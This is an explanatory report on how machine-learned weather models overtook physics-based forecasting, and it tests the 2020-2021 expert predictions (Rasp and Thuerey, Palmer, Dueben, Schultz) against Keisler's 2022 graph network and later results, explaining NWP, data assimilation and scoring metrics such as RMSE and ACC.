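# Machine-learned weather forecasting as a test of how well experts predict jumps in AI capability

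## How weather forecasts are made and scored

Machine-learned weather forecasting uses neural networks trained on records of past weather. Numerical weather prediction (NWP), which weather services have relied on for decades, instead uses a computer to solve the physical equations of the atmosphere step by step on a grid. Until early 2022, the best neural networks did no better at global forecasting than a physical simulation on a coarse grid. By the end of 2023, several neural networks outscored the world's best physics-based system on most standard measures. Most of the specialists who wrote down their expectations only a year or two earlier had thought such a result unlikely or a long way off.

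The episode therefore has both a written expectation and a measured outcome, which is unusual for a jump in AI capability. Understanding either requires knowing roughly how weather services make and score forecasts.

### From observation to forecast

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) traces the idea behind NWP to Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes, who proposed at the start of the twentieth century that the laws of physics could be used to predict future states of the atmosphere from a known one. Lewis Fry Richardson tried the calculation by hand in 1922, with little success. A group in Princeton ran the first computer version in 1950, and the first real-time forecasts followed in Stockholm in 1954. Solving the full set of equations became possible only with the supercomputers of the 1970s.

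A forecast today starts with observations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a joint body of European states founded in 1975, receives around 800 million of them a day. About 60 million pass quality control and become available to its forecasting system, according to *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments, and the rest from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. Even this many observations leave gaps, and meteorologists have to infer temperature from the radiation that satellites measure.

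Data assimilation fills the gaps by combining the new observations with a short forecast that started from the previous estimate of the atmosphere's state, weighting each by its reliability. Suppose the short forecast puts the temperature at some spot at 10 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C, while a thermometer there reads 12 °C, with a typical error of 2 °C as a measure of the surrounding area. Weighting by the inverse square of the error gives the forecast four times the weight of the thermometer, so the combined estimate is 10.4 °C. Since 1997, ECMWF has used a method called 4D-Var to solve a much larger version of this problem. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on the subject, 4D-Var repeatedly adjusts the starting point of the short forecast to bring the forecast closer to observations spread over space and time, while still obeying the physical laws.

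The result, called the analysis, is the best available estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment, and the next forecast starts from it. Modigliani and colleagues write that without this constant correction, forecasts would soon be little more skillful than predictions based only on the local climate.

To make the forecast itself, the model divides the atmosphere into grid cells. It applies the equations for motion, mass and heat, together with the gas law, to calculate each cell's wind, pressure, density and temperature a few minutes later, then repeats the step from the new state. In 2015 ECMWF's highest-resolution model took 1,440 ten-minute steps to reach day ten, on about two million columns of cells. Many important processes, such as individual clouds and turbulence, are smaller than a cell, so the model estimates their average effect on the cell with simplified formulas called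 parameterisations. According to *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), one 15-day run on a 9 km grid takes about 52 minutes on 64 computers with 128 processor cores each.

A machine-learned weather model replaces this step. It takes in an analysis and predicts the state of the atmosphere typically six hours later, then uses its own output to forecast later days. The models that caused the surprise of 2022 and 2023 did not replace the earlier steps, so they still needed satellites and data assimilation done by others.

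The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the analysis grow, and a single forecast doesn't show how reliable it is. Weather services therefore run an ensemble, which is a set of many forecasts for the same period that start from slightly different states and often use slightly different physics. ECMWF's ensemble has 50 such members plus an unperturbed one. The further the members spread apart, the less predictable the weather is.

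In the last stage, post-processing, statistical methods remove a model's systematic errors and adapt its output to local conditions (Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues, 2021, *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*). Regional models with finer grids also take over from the global model at this stage. ECMWF's output reaches users roughly six to seven hours after the forecast's nominal start time.

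### The systems behind the comparisons

ECMWF's physics-based software is the Integrated Forecasting System, or IFS. It includes models of the atmosphere, the ocean and ocean waves, as well as the data assimilation. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that forecasters widely regard the IFS as the gold standard, which is why nearly every new model is compared with it. Its two products relevant here are HRES, the single high-resolution forecast, and ENS, the ensemble. (ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* declared the name HRES obsolete in May 2026 and now uses "Ensemble Control Forecast", but the studies of the period all use the old name.) The American counterpart is the Global Forecast System, or GFS, the main physics-based global model of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

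ECMWF upgrades the IFS about once a year, so the daily analyses in its archive were made with different versions of the system. Those from 1995 come from a much cruder version than those from 2015. A reanalysis avoids this inconsistency by running one fixed assimilation system over decades of old observations. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, uses the 2016 version of the IFS and gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940, on a grid of roughly 30 km.

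ERA5 is well suited to training neural networks, although it was not designed for that. A network learns from inputs paired with correct answers, which in many fields people have to write by hand. ERA5 already contains the answers. If the input is the atmosphere at noon, the answer is the atmosphere at six in the evening. The dataset has a value for every grid cell at every hour, even over empty ocean, and no software upgrade partway through creates false changes in the weather.

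ERA5 also has defects. It is partly a model product, and its rainfall sometimes differs a good deal from what rain gauges record. Rasp and colleagues point out that its analysis for midnight uses observations from up to nine hours afterwards, while the live system can wait only three, so it has an advantage that no live forecast can share. They cite a test with GraphCast, a machine-learned model from Google DeepMind, in which the choice between start times with the long and the short look-ahead changed the error by up to 5%. This matters because the margin between two good systems is often about that large.

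### Error, correlation and skill

The customary variable for comparing global forecasts is Z500, the geopotential at the level where air pressure has fallen to 500 hPa, about 5.5 km up. Geopotential is height multiplied by the strength of gravity, so a map of Z500 is in effect a map of how high that pressure level lies. Its ridges and troughs steer the weather below. Four places of equal area, with invented heights in metres, are enough to show how the scoring works:

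| Place | Usual height for the date | Forecast | Analysis | Error | Forecast anomaly | Actual anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,500 | 5,550 | 5,560 | −10 | +50 | +60 |
| B | 5,600 | 5,640 | 5,620 | +20 | +40 | +20 |
| C | 5,700 | 5,680 | 5,660 | +20 | −20 | −40 |
| D | 5,800 | 5,760 | 5,760 | 0 | −40 | −40 |

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical size of the error, with large errors counting for more:

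$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(f_i-o_i)^2}$$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast at place $i$, $o_i$ is the analysis for the same place and time, and $N$ is the number of places. The weight $w_i$ reflects area, since the cells of a latitude-longitude grid shrink towards the poles. In the example all weights are 1. The squared errors are 100, 400, 400 and 0, and their mean is 225, so the RMSE is 15 metres. The average error, ignoring sign, is 12.5 metres.

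The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) leaves out what anyone could have known from the calendar. It compares departures from the usual value for the date, written $f'_i$ for the forecast and $o'_i$ for the analysis:

$$\mathrm{ACC}=\frac{\sum_i w_i f'_i\,o'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i f'^{\,2}_i\;\sum_i w_i o'^{\,2}_i}}$$

The products in the example sum to 6,200 and the two sums of squares are 6,100 and 7,200, which gives an ACC of about 0.94. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that puts every ridge where a trough should be scores −1. The ACC depends on the pattern of the anomalies but not on their strength, so halving all four forecast anomalies leaves it at 0.94 while raising the RMSE from 15 to about 25 metres. According to ECMWF, a forecast with an ACC below 0.6 no longer places large weather systems usefully. The unperturbed IFS forecast typically falls to 0.6 around day eight or nine.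 Bauer and colleagues use 0.8 as the threshold for high accuracy.

A skill score gives the share of some reference forecast's error that a better forecast removes:

$$\mathrm{SS}=1-\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{forecast}}}{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{reference}}}$$

ECMWF's usual reference is persistence, the assumption that the weather will stay as it is. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for machine-learned forecasting, gives errors for the IFS over 2017 and 2018. At five days, the IFS had a Z500 error of 334 m²/s², or about 34 metres of height, and persistence had an error of 1,033, so the skill was 1 − 334/1,033, or 68%. At three days, the errors were 154 and 936, and the skill was 84%. A skill score means little without its reference, because the same five-day forecast has a skill of only 59% when compared with the average weather for the week of the year, which had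 an error of 816.

These scores apply to single forecasts. Forecasters use other scores for ensembles, mainly the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which covers the whole spread of predicted outcomes.

### One day per decade

Progress can also be measured by how many days ahead forecasts still reach a chosen level of accuracy. The number of days ahead is called the lead time. One of ECMWF's headline scores is the lead time at which the ACC of Z500 falls below 80%, which was about seven days in the years before 2021.

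By this kind of measure, physics-based forecasting improved at a steady rate. Bauer and colleagues put the gain at about one day per decade for forecasts three to ten days ahead, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. ECMWF (2020) gave the same figure for HRES and one and a half days per decade for its ensemble. According to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020), a one-week forecast in 2020 was about as good as a typical three-day forecast in 1980, a gain of four days in forty years, which is also about one day per decade.

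This steady improvement relied on much more computing. ECMWF's first model, in 1979, had grid cells about 200 km wide and 15 vertical levels; from 2016 HRES ran at about 9 km with 137 levels. Computing power in the field grew about tenfold every five years from the 1980s on, so each extra day of forecast came with roughly a hundredfold increase in computing. Better satellites, assimilation and parameterisations also contributed, and Bauer and colleagues warn that the contributions are hard to separate because each improvement helps the others.

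Estimates that Rasp and colleagues quote in the 2023 paper put the limit of predictability for mid-latitude weather at about 15 days, compared with a practical limit of about 10 at the time. Imperfect models are thought to account for roughly half of that five-day gap, and imperfect starting states for the other half. If that is right, a network that replaces only the model could extend forecasts by perhaps two and a half days at most, which would still be about 25 years of progress at the old pace.

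The IFS keeps improving, so matching last year's version is not enough for a new model. According to ECMWF, the November 2024 upgrade improved the system's skill more than any other in over a decade. Pangu-Weather, a machine-learned model from the Chinese company Huawei, beat HRES on standard scores when it appeared. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) found that by 2025 the IFS was slightly ahead again. According to the paper, the physics-based IFS tends to catch up with any neural network whose developers do not retrain it on recent analyses.

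### Jump, overtaking and adoption lag

A capability jump is progress on a task that is far faster than the earlier trend or than specialists expected. Weather forecasting has records of both the trend and the expectations. Here the term refers to the machine-learned models' rise from well behind the IFS to ahead of it in under two years, not to a sudden large improvement in forecasts. Haiden and colleagues put the machine-learned models' lead over the IFS at about a third of a day in 2025, on upper-air scores outside the tropics. At the ordinary rate of one day per decade, that equals a little over three years of progress.

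A new method overtakes the established one when it scores better on most of a stated set of variables and lead times in a like-for-like test. Rasp and colleagues convert all forecasts to the same 1.5° grid before scoring them, so that coarser models are not penalized for their resolution. They also compare the IFS with its own analysis instead of ERA5, because against ERA5 it would have an error from the start of the forecast. A test that ignores such details can favor one model for reasons unrelated to forecast skill, especially at short lead times.

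A forecast is operational when an agency runs it on a fixed schedule and guarantees and supports it. The adoption lag is the time from the first public evidence that a new method matches the old one to its operational use by a given agency. Lags in this field have been long. 4D-Var took more than ten years to develop and put into service. ECMWF adopted it in 1997, followed by Météo-France in 2000, the British Met Office in 2004, the Japanese and Canadian services in 2005 and the US Naval Research Laboratory in 2009. The lags would be even longer if counted from the first public evidence instead of from ECMWF's adoption.

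Weather is a good test of predictions about AI mostly because of how forecasts are scored. Meteorologists check their forecasts every day, over the whole globe, against what happened, which Bauer and colleagues count as an advantage over many other sciences. A ten-day forecast can be scored after ten days. The scoring rules also predate the machine-learned models. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, approved the current standard grid in 2011, and forecasting centres regularly exchange scores under its common procedures. Nobody designed the rules to favour or exclude neural networks. Research papers usually score a past year, such as 2018 or 2020, which is weaker evidence than a live trial because developers can tune a model, even unintentionally, to weather that has already happened. The live comparisons that ECMWF has run since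 2023 do not have this weakness.

These scores measure some kinds of forecast skill better than others. Z500 describes the broad flow of the atmosphere, and a global average of its errors over a year gives little information about how well a single violent storm was forecast. Heat waves and other extremes are rare by definition, so they hardly affect the RMSE, however much they matter to the people they affect.

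## The 2020 prediction that there was too little training data

Researchers at ECMWF made the first attempt to replace a whole global forecast model with a neural network. In *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models*, Dueben and Bauer (2018) trained what they called a toy model on hourly ERA5 maps of a single field, Z500, from 2010 to 2017. Its global grid had just 1,860 points, 6° apart. The network predicted the change over the next hour from one map, and repeating the step gave forecasts for several days.

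A "global" network took in all 1,860 points and predicted the change at all of them at once, but it did little better than persistence. A "local" network took in a nine-by-nine patch of points and predicted the change at the centre, and the same network did this for every point except those near the poles. The local network beat persistence throughout a five-day forecast, and early in the forecast it also beat a very coarse version of the IFS.

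Dueben and Bauer first tried to predict six hours or a day ahead in a single step, with little success. Their results improved a lot when they switched to a reanalysis with hourly maps. They also preferred one network for all locations, because a separate network for each grid point could learn only from that point's history. They still expected that such models would hardly be able to compete with conventional ones in the medium range (roughly two days to two weeks ahead), and they advised starting with short-range and regional forecasts. According to ECMWF's *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*, weather centres treated full machine-learned replacements for conventional models as a testbed and "scientific playground" rather than a serious alternative.

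Weyn, Durran and Caruana, a group at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, were more hopeful. In *Can Machines Learn to Predict Weather?* (2019), they trained a network on 24 years of an American reanalysis of the Northern Hemisphere, in six-hour steps. For lead times up to three days, it easily beat the barotropic vorticity equation, the simplified physics behind the first computer forecasts of 1950. It could also predict troughs deepening and filling, which that equation cannot represent, but it was still much less accurate than an operational model. They warned that more input fields would generally need more training data, and that reanalyses went back only about 60 years. They also cited a hint that 60 years might be enough. In an experiment with simulated weather, Sebastian Scher and Gabriele Messori had found little extra benefit from training on more than 100 years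 of it.

The next model from Weyn, Durran and Caruana, described in *Improving data-driven global weather prediction using deep convolutional neural networks* (2020), covered the whole globe at a spacing of about 1.9°, with four fields. They also changed the training objective to count errors over a full 24 hours of chained steps, because a network trained only to get the next step right can drift into unrealistic states once it has to work from its own output. The earlier model's forecasts were better than climatology, the average weather for the date, for about five days. The new model's were better for seven days, and those of ECMWF's operational system for nine. The researchers estimated that their network was two to three days of lead time behind, which is 20 to 30 years of progress in numerical weather prediction at a gain of one day per decade.

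These studies used different data, grids and test periods, so it was hard to tell which network was best. WeatherBench, published in February 2020, provided the same ERA5 data on three coarse grids, the same test years (2017 and 2018) and the same main task of predicting Z500 and the temperature at about 1.5 km, three and five days ahead. It also included runs of the IFS on coarse grids as a more realistic target than the full system. Rasp and colleagues also discussed whether there was enough training data. Forty years of hourly maps make about 350,000 examples, but the weather changes little from one hour to the next. If a new weather situation arises once a day, there are only about 15,000 examples. They thought it hard to say without trying whether that would be enough, and suggested training on climate simulations first if it was not.

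### Three days in one jump

In August 2020, Stephan Rasp and Nils Thuerey, both at the Technical University of Munich, followed that suggestion in *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations*. Rasp had led the work on WeatherBench.

Their network was convolutional, like most image-recognition software of the time. Each layer of such a network slides small filters across a map and passes the result to the next layer. Theirs had 19 blocks of two layers, and each layer had 128 filters measuring three grid points by three. A shortcut around each block adds the block's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Networks with these shortcuts are called residual networks, or "Resnets". The input was 38 fields at each of three times, six hours apart, including wind, temperature, humidity and geopotential at seven levels. The grid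 had 2,048 points about 5.6° apart.

Rasp and Thuerey trained a separate network for each lead time, such as three or five days, to predict the weather at that time directly from today's weather. They also trained a version that took the lead time as an extra input, which did better at five days. They had tried chaining six-hour steps, but the errors compounded. Chaining also requires a model to predict every field it needs as input for the next step, not just the few of interest.

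Before using ERA5, they trained the network on 150 years of weather from a climate model. Simulated weather never happened, but it follows much the same physics as the real thing. They then continued training on ERA5 for 1979 to 2015 with a learning rate a hundred times lower, so that the network adjusted what it had learned instead of starting over. The Z500 errors, in m²/s², were as follows:

| Forecast | 3 days | 5 days |
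|---|---|---|
| WeatherBench's simple convolutional network, direct | 626 | 757 |
| The 2020 Washington network, six-hour steps | 373 | 611 |
| Resnet, climate simulations only | 323 | 561 |
| Resnet, ERA5 only | 314 | 561 |
| Resnet, climate simulations then ERA5 | 268 | 523 |
| IFS on a 1.9° grid | 268 | 463 |
| Operational IFS | 154 | 334 |

Pretraining reduced the three-day error by about 15%. A network trained only on simulations did almost as well as one trained only on ERA5, which is good evidence that the simulations were a fair substitute for real weather data. The best network matched the coarse IFS at three days, although Rasp and Thuerey pointed out that nobody had tuned the IFS for such a coarse grid. Its error was still 74% larger than the operational IFS's, at about 27 metres of height against 16. Differences in scoring are far too small to explain that gap, since Rasp later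 suggested, in *Progress of AI-weather models over time*, a margin of 10% either way when comparing scores from different papers.

### Signs of a ceiling

Rasp and Thuerey lacked the resources to test whether a larger network on a finer grid could have closed the gap, so they looked at how much worse the three-day forecast became with a smaller network or a coarser grid.

Coarser grids of 11.25° and 22.5° gave worse forecasts, so finer grids could be expected to help. Tests of smaller networks cut the 128 filters per layer to 64, 32 and 16, dividing the number of adjustable parameters by about four each time. Larger networks made smaller errors on the test years, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. Meanwhile, the errors on the training years kept falling faster than those on the test years. This is overfitting, in which the network learns accidental features of its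 examples that do not carry over to new weather.

Overfitting was also worse at longer lead times. Rasp and Thuerey's explanation was that similar starting states lead to a wider range of outcomes after five days than after one. A network that minimizes squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes, and estimating that average takes more examples when the range is wider. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n cases is uncertain by about σ/√n, so twice the spread requires four times as many cases for the same precision.

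The researchers found another sign of too little training data when they checked which changes to the input would most affect the output. For the temperature over London three days ahead, the network usually relied on the weather to the west, as a meteorologist would expect. In one example, though, the influential area stretched across North America as far as Hawaii, much too far for a disturbance to travel in three days. The network had probably picked up a coincidence in its training data.

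They concluded from this that there was likely a ceiling on skill for a given amount of data. Their plain-language summary states that the gap to the best physical models is "unlikely to be closed with a purely data-driven approach" because there is too little training data.

The inference was reasonable, but it was broader than the evidence. The experiments varied the grid and the size of a network that always forecast three days ahead in a single step, and did not test how much data a different kind of network would need. Rasp and Thuerey mentioned recent deep learning work in which even larger networks did better despite overfitting, and wondered whether that would hold for weather.

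### Palmer's theoretical argument

For theoretical support, they cited *A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030* (Palmer, 2020), an essay by a physicist at Oxford. Palmer considered it "extremely unlikely" that AI could completely replace NWP in the medium range, but he wanted AI to take over from regional models by 2030, refining global forecasts down to the scale of a postcode.

Palmer's first argument is about analogues, which are past days that closely resemble today. One way to forecast from data alone is to find an analogue and look up what happened next. Palmer cited an estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find two states of the Northern Hemisphere's atmosphere that agree to within observational error, and only forty years of records were available.

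Palmer also based his prediction on how forecast errors grow. Meteorologists can calculate which small changes to the starting state would most improve a given forecast. These changes are usually in fine details, which later grow into differences between whole weather systems. Such details account for very little of the variation in past weather. Palmer expected a network trained on limited data to learn the large patterns that dominate the record and miss the small ones the forecast depends on, which a physical model with a fine grid can represent. For forecasts seven to ten days ahead, he concluded, "I do not believe AI will ever compete seriously with NWP [numerical weather prediction]."

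The number 10³⁰ is so large because the match has to hold everywhere at once. Suppose the hemisphere had ten regions with independent weather, and a past day had a one in a thousand chance of matching today in each region (both numbers are invented). A match for a single region would then occur about every three years, while the chance of a match in all ten on the same day would be one in 10³⁰. A model that learns how the weather in one region changes, given the region and its surroundings, needs only regional matches. The WeatherBench paper had already noted that weather patterns recur, but only on local scales. The argument about small details is harder to answer in theory because it depends on how much those details affect the forecast and how many of them a network can learn.

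### Keisler's six-hour step

In February 2022 Ryan Keisler released a model that he had designed and trained on his own (*Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, Keisler 2022). It went back to chained six-hour steps, but with a much fuller description of the atmosphere. The model predicts six variables (temperature, geopotential, humidity and three components of wind) at 13 pressure levels. This gives 78 values, or channels, at each of 65,160 points on a 1° grid, for a total of about 5 million numbers. By Keisler's count, this was 50 to 2,000 times as many as the earlier networks predicted.

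Each step has three stages. The encoder first moves the data to a smaller grid. Keisler spread this grid's 5,882 nodes almost evenly over the globe, about 330 km apart, to avoid the crowding of latitude-longitude points near the poles. Each node condenses the data from the latitude-longitude points around it into 256 numbers. The network learns during training what these numbers should represent.

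The second stage, the processor, uses a method called message passing to model how neighbouring areas affect each other. For each pair of neighbouring nodes, a small neural network calculates a "message" from the numbers at both. Another small network then updates each node using its own numbers and the messages it receives. If there is a storm west of Ireland, the node over Ireland receives information about wind and pressure from the node to its west. The processor does this nine times. Information moves one node further each round, so it can travel about 3,000 km, farther than even the jet stream carries air in six hours.

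The decoder finally returns to the original grid and predicts how much each of the 78 channels will change at each point. Adding this change to the starting state $x_t$ gives the state six hours later:

$$\hat{x}_{t+6}=x_t+D\big(P(E(x_t)),\,x_t\big)$$

Here $E$, $P$ and $D$ are the encoder, processor and decoder. The result becomes the input for the next step, and twenty steps make a five-day forecast. Keisler also tried steps of three and twelve hours, and both gave worse forecasts. Changes over twelve hours are more complicated to learn. Three-hour steps presumably did worse because a forecast needs twice as many of them, and each adds some error.

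To keep the errors from building up, Keisler trained the model on chains of steps, much as the Washington group had done but over longer periods. Leaving out the weights for area and air density, the quantity that training minimizes is

$$L=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\lVert\frac{\hat{x}_{t+6n}-x_{t+6n}}{\sigma}\right\rVert^2$$

where $N$ was 4, then 8, then 12, so the last round of training covered three days. The scale σ is the typical change of each variable over three hours. Dividing by it makes errors count in proportion to how fast the variable normally changes, and Keisler found this to be one of the choices that mattered most. He also began the training on a coarser 2° grid, which improved the final result for reasons he did not understand.

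Keisler's model had 6.7 million parameters and produced a five-day forecast in 0.8 seconds. Training took five and a half days on one graphics processor and cost about $370 at cloud prices. The model showed no sign of overfitting, since its errors on the training years and on the years held back for testing were indistinguishable. Keisler did not use any climate simulations.

### How close it came

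Keisler's model clearly beat both the Resnet and the Washington network. Compared with the physics-based systems of 2020, its errors outside the tropics were generally smaller than the American GFS's and somewhat larger than ECMWF's. Keisler called it comparable to both systems, with several caveats.

The most important caveat to Keisler's comparison with the GFS and ECMWF is that his forecasts started from ERA5, which gave them the advantage of later observations. He corrected for this roughly by counting each forecast as six hours shorter than it was, which is half the length of ERA5's 12-hour assimilation window. He was also forecasting past weather, while the GFS and ECMWF scores came from forecasts made before the weather happened. Finally, he scored everything at a resolution of about 1° to 1.5°, which is standard practice but does not measure the finer detail in physical models that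 run at around 10 km.

The model's maps became smoother as the forecast went on, and after about six days hexagonal patterns appeared in them, apparently because of the shape of the internal grid. Still, a second version trained on GFS output worked with live data. In one example, 22 minutes before NOAA published the relevant data, it predicted how a new GFS forecast would differ from the previous one.

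### How much data forty years contain

The Resnet and Keisler's model both learned from about forty years of ERA5 and were similar in size, with roughly 5 million and 6.7 million parameters respectively. Only the Resnet overfitted, mostly because the two models had to learn different things.

For a network that predicts three days ahead in one step, a training example consists of the weather over a large part of the globe and the weather that followed three days later. WeatherBench's estimate of 15,000 separate weather situations is a sensible count of such examples. Each example is also a poor guide to the others, because small initial differences have three days to grow. They grow much less over six hours. The change at any place then depends mainly on conditions nearby, and similar conditions occur somewhere on Earth all the time, so a cold front over the Atlantic in 1985 can help the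 model predict one over the Pacific in 2020. Chance correlations between London and Hawaii are also less of a danger, since nothing near Hawaii can affect London within six hours.

Keisler's model also had more values to predict than the Resnet. The Resnet's three main output fields, at every grid point and every hour from 1979 to 2015, amount to about 2 billion values, or some 400 per parameter. Keisler's training data contained about 530 billion, or some 80,000 per parameter. Neighbouring values are closely related, so the real advantage was much smaller than these figures suggest, but every additional level and variable adds information about how the atmosphere moves from one state to the next.

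Keisler describes his model as interpolating between patterns from its training data, which is easier when the patterns are small in space and time. With an extremely dense grid and very short time steps, he writes, a network would "only" have to learn the physical laws, which are fairly compact. The effective amount of training data therefore depends on how the task is set up, whereas Rasp and Thuerey had treated it as fixed by the historical record.

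But short steps were not enough by themselves. The Washington group had used them since 2019 and was still days behind. A model given only four fields lacks much of the information that determines the next state. Small experiments had given little reason to expect that more fields would help. Dueben and Bauer had added surface temperature to their toy model without improving its Z500 forecasts, and the Washington group had tried two more levels of geopotential with no benefit. Hardware also made a difference. Keisler's processor had 40 GB of memory, while Rasp and Thuerey's had 11 GB.

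Keisler also did not isolate the cause of the improvement. He ran many small experiments to get the best forecast his resources allowed, rather than to test each change separately. He thought the denser description of the atmosphere was only "likely partially responsible". The new type of network and the scaling of the errors may also have contributed a good deal.

Dueben and Bauer had already recognized in 2018 that short time steps are easier to learn and that one network for all locations makes better use of the data. But they expected the time step to shrink in proportion to the grid spacing, as it does in physical models. By that rule, going from their 6° grid to Keisler's 1° grid would have required ten-minute steps, and standard reanalyses do not provide data that often. Keisler's model worked with six-hour steps, 36 times as long.

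### The broad claim and the narrow one

Rasp and Thuerey made two versions of their prediction. The broad one, in the summary, was that a purely data-driven approach was unlikely to close the gap with the best physical models. Keisler closed most of the gap within 18 months, and by the end of 2023 other networks trained on ERA5 had closed the rest on most standard scores. Both the broad prediction and the reason given for it, that there was too little training data, were wrong.

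Rasp and Thuerey were right that a ceiling exists. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026), Subramanian and colleagues trained networks of a plain, general-purpose design on ERA5, varying their size and computing budget. One with 204 million parameters beat HRES on forecasts for 2020 and matched GraphCast. With larger computing budgets the gains began to level off, most likely because the networks were training repeatedly on the same limited data. The ceiling is therefore above the level of HRES, whereas Rasp and Thuerey had placed it below.

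Palmer's prediction about days seven to ten took longer to test because Keisler's model became unstable at about that point. In 2023, GraphCast had a lower average error than HRES at those lead times. But Palmer's stricter standard was reliable probabilities for extreme weather, which average error hardly measures.

The narrow version appears in the discussion at the end of Rasp and Thuerey's paper. They expected that training on all available data at the highest possible resolution would greatly improve the forecasts, which proved correct. They doubted only that there was enough data "for the resolutions of current operational NWP models", meaning about 10 km. This could mean that no network could challenge a model that runs at 10 km, in which case it was wrong, as the broad claim was. It could also mean that there is too little data to train a network that itself runs at 10 km. Keisler's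 result doesn't test this second reading, because his grid cells were about 110 km wide at the equator. The networks that outscored HRES in 2023 do not settle it either, because they learned from ERA5, whose grid is about 30 km.

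## What specialists in 2020 and 2021 said was still missing

Specialists named other obstacles besides a shortage of training data. Peter Dueben set out several in a 2020 lecture, *Machine learning for weather and climate predictions*. Dueben coordinated ECMWF's machine-learning work and had built the 2018 toy model with Peter Bauer. In the lecture he showed real Z500 maps beside the toy model's forecasts and asked the audience which was which. He then asked whether such networks were the future of global forecasting, and answered "Unlikely…".

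He explained that the simulations were unstable and that it was unclear how to make them obey conservation laws, such as the rule that moving air neither gains nor loses mass. Nobody knew how to make the networks more complex or how to get the interactions between weather features right, and there were only about 40 years of data. Dueben gave the same answer, without the point about conservation, in another talk that year, *Machine Learning for weather predictions at ECMWF*. He also explained why it was so hard for networks to compete: "Because our models are astonishing!" A global simulation of the time had about a billion degrees of freedom (numbers that can vary independently) and decades of development behind it.

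Specialists who argued from complexity assumed that a competitor would need similar detail. Keisler's 2022 network described the atmosphere with about 5 million numbers rather than a billion, and still came close to ECMWF's scores. ECMWF later noted that the successful networks typically used about 13 levels and did not explicitly represent clouds. Instability also mattered less than it had seemed to, since Keisler's forecasts were competitive for about a week before they broke down.

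On one slide, Dueben asked how a network could handle three-dimensional data on the irregular grids that cover a sphere evenly. For the solution, he wrote three question marks, followed by "Maybe Geometric deep learning and Graph Neural Networks" and a reference to a master's thesis. This came close to the eventual solution, and Keisler used a graph neural network less than two years later.

Dueben was much more hopeful about nowcasting, or forecasting a few hours ahead. Errors cannot build up in so short a time, and most weather moves with the wind instead of developing. A nowcast also needs only local data, so each day of records provides many separate examples. Keisler later gained much the same advantages in medium-range forecasting by chaining six-hour steps.

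### The breakthroughs that Schultz and colleagues asked for

Schultz and colleagues at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany gave the most systematic judgement in February 2021. They thought it "not inconceivable" that numerical weather models would one day become obsolete, but wrote that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first.

Their question was broader than Dueben's. They asked whether deep learning could take in raw observations and produce the finished forecast, replacing data assimilation, the forecast model and post-processing together. The networks of 2022 and 2023 replaced only the forecast model, so their success does not refute the statement about the whole chain. ECMWF reported in 2025 that its own network for forecasting straight from observations was still behind the IFS. But many of the article's requirements also apply to the forecast model, and the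 outcome for that part of the chain is now clear.

**Physical constraints.** Schultz and colleagues expected success to "hinge on the consideration of physical constraints in the NN design". One way to add a constraint is to penalize unphysical behaviour during training. For the total mass of the air, $M$, the quantity to minimize could be

$$L=L_{\text{error}}+\lambda\,(M_{\text{forecast}}-M_{\text{start}})^2$$

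where $L_{\text{error}}$ is the usual forecast error and λ sets how much a change in mass counts. The researchers argued that a network with such a rule would not have to spend parameters and training time on discovering it.

Most of the successful networks had no physical constraints. Olivetti and Messori (2024) reviewed the leading models in *Advances and prospects of deep learning for medium-range extreme weather forecasting* and noted that this is typical of deep learning approaches. In his WMO prize lecture, *Ensemble Weather and Climate Prediction*, Tim Palmer (2024) described the new method with some surprise: "No knowledge of the laws of physics needed!"

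A rough calculation suggests why medium-range forecasts could tolerate this. Suppose a network wrongly adds 0.01% to the mass of the atmosphere at every step (an invented figure). With hourly steps, like those of Dueben's toy model, a ten-day forecast takes 240 steps, and the surplus reaches 2.4%. That would raise average surface pressure by about 24 hPa, enough to ruin the forecast. With six-hour steps there are 40 steps, and the error is about 4 hPa. Training on chains of steps, as Keisler did, reduces it further. Each new forecast also starts from a fresh analysis, so the error can't carry over from one forecast to the next, whereas a climate simulation runs for decades without a fresh start.

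The networks also learned a good deal of physics indirectly. Schultz and colleagues had written that a network's forecasts would be consistent with each other "only to the extent that this is already embedded in the data". ERA5 has much of this consistency because a physical model helped produce it.

*Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (2024) describes NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional solver for the large-scale flow with neural networks. Its ensemble forecasts had a better CRPS than the best physics-based ones. Building in physical constraints was therefore one way to make a competitive model, but it wasn't required.

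Schultz and colleagues wrote that much remained to be done before networks could estimate uncertainty as well as existing ensembles. They discussed Bayesian deep learning, in which a network learns a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single value. A network needs uncertainty estimates to replace ENS, though not to outscore HRES. In March 2024, Olivetti and Messori still listed the lack of good uncertainty estimates as a challenge. The requirement was met in July 2025, when ECMWF put a machine-learned ensemble into operation, about two years after single machine-learned forecasts had overtaken HRES. ECMWF had found that training the network directly on the CRPS worked better than the diffusion method common in image generators.

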